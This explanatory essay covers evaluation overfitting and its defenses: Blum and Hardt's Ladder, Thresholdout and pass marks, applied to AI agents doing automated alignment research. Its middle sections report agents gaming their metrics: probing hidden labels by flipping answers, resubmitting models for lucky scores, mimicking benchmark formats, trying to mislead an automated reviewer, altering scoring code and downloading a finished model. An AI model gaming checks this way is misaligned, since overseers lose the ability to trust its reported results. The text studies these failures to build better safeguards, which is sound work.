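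The bounds are worst cases, but an agent can still inflate its score substantially using only pass/fail results. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on a test with hidden yes/no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps every submission that gets at least half the labels right, and combines these by majority vote on each item. The attack uses only whether each submission reached 50 percent, which a pass mark at 50 percent reveals. On 2,000 items, the combined answer would score about 54 percent after 60 guesses and 65 percent after 1,000, although its true accuracy is 50 percent. The best of the 1,000 guesses would score only 53.6 percent.

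All of these bounds concern sampling error, which is the difference between a score on 2,000 items and the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. They do not establish whether the score measures true safety.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Developers often need more than a pass or a fail, because an agent makes faster progress when it can see how well each method works. As a compromise, they can release a score only when it crosses a threshold.

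Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. It works as follows:

1. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the best error rate so far by more than a fixed margin, release it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, repeat the previous best.

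An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of 0.05 only about 20 times. Most answers therefore show only that there was no significant improvement, which keeps the number of possible histories small. With k submissions, n labels and a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When a competition releases nearly exact scores, the majority-vote attack produces an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

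The guarantee is most useful for long searches on large tests. For 60 attempts on 2,000 items, even the best margin guarantees only that the error is at most about 25 points, compared with 10.6 points for 60 pass/fail answers. The actual error may be far smaller. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score was off by no more than would be expected by luck from that many random guesses, while ordinary leaderboard scores became badly biased. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that a randomized version has an error of the order of 1/n^0.4, so halving the error takes about six times as much data instead of eight.

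The reusable holdout by Dwork and colleagues applies a similar idea to the gap between two datasets. The researcher can study a training set directly but can query a hidden set only through the Thresholdout algorithm. For each question, the algorithm compares the average result on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training result, so the researcher learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them draw on the budget.

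Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 records in both the training set and the hidden set and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Without Thresholdout, the classifier scored over 63 percent on the hidden set because the analyst had already used that set to choose variables. Its true accuracy was 50 percent. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate. In a second test, where 20 variables were related to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. In automated research, the training set could be a public development test and the hidden set could be the test that decides whether a method passes.

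Running several agents in parallel weakens these protections if each has its own Ladder and they share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyzes the equivalent problem of a participant with several accounts, and finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A single Ladder for the whole team avoids this. Developers can also keep adding test items. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) extends the theory to datasets that grow during use.

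When people reuse a test, they seem to overfit to it less than the worst cases suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who check only whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Automated researchers may not limit themselves to that check.

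### Agents that maximized performance on a research problem

Reports from 2026 describe AI agents doing alignment research scored by a numerical metric. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The agents tried to maximize the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

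The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and saw their score each time. They exploited this in several ways:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.
- They changed the answer to a single test item and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five items they were least sure of.
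- In a mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher.
- In a coding task, they ran the programs to find out which ones worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

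The Ladder would block some of this. On a 2,000-item test, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05 points, so a Ladder with a one-point margin would hide the effect of that change. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin by a statistical test. It is more vulnerable, because an agent that changes two answers and gets both right improves by 2/n, which exceeds the required margin of about √2/n. Neither version would prevent the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, which also raised the score on new items.

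### Agents that maximized safety under a pass mark for capability

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten problems, including deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes.

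The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. Closing 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gives a score of 25 percent, while failing to improve on even one gives zero. A separate pass mark for capability disqualified a method if its 95 percent confidence interval on any of three tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

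This design reverses the usual roles, because it maximizes safety and sets a floor on capability. The floor was also loose, since the size of the tests meant a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but a drop on all ten is unlikely to be chance. The search appears to have used much of the allowed loss, as optimizers tend to do.

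A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better result, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

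A pass mark would not stop repeated attempts. If a model's true score is one standard deviation of the noise below the mark, and the noise is normally distributed and independent between runs, the model passes 16 percent of the time. Over five runs, it has a 58 percent chance of passing at least once. A pass mark does remove the incentive to repeat after the first pass, which maximizing the score never does.

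Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, whose ideas did worse on every problem they tried. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test. The agents' result also came from the best of roughly 150 methods, so it was biased upward, as Chen and colleagues note. If all 150 methods had been equally good, with independent errors, the best result would have been about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

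Neither project compared targeting a pass mark on the safety metric with maximizing it, and no published experiment with automated alignment researchers appears to have done so.

### Related evidence on gaming

Agents that train models for capability have gamed their metrics too. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly exploited a benchmark whose public "train" subset contained the evaluation data. In earlier versions of the experiment, which had simpler instructions, one agent altered the scoring code, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given.

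Selecting agents for high scores does not always make them game more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's software and kept versions that scored better. The researchers measured gaming on a type of task not used in the selection, writing fast code for graphics processors. The rate fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 39 percent for an intermediate version and 32 percent for a later one. A human-designed agent's rate was 39 percent. The result comes from a single lineage, and the experiment doesn't identify which changes reduced the gaming.

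### Results on fresh tests

The methods the agents found were partly real improvements. Wen and colleagues applied two methods developed on chat data to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. A third, applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the benchmarks could no longer serve as a fresh test of the winner. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model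 on almost every problem and length of conversation. By contrast, searching on a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalized.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the model's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Petri scores were used both to guide the search and to measure the final result, so the 65 percent is the best of many scores and was not confirmed by a separate test.

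A developer using a pass mark can keep a second hidden test in reserve and use it only after a method passes the first. If the reserve test also has 2,000 items and the developer uses it once, the bound on the error falls from 4.2 points to 2.7. A worthless method that passed the first test by luck has only a 5 percent chance of passing the reserve test. In the earlier example, where one idea in a hundred works, the share of passing methods that actually work rises from 14 to 72 percent.

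The reserve test gradually becomes less fresh as methods fail it and the agent resumes its search. When the agent learns only that each method failed, five uses raise the bound on the reserve test to 3.4 points. The reserve test should also come from a different source. Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data still worked on their harder test questions, so they recommend testing on entirely new datasets.
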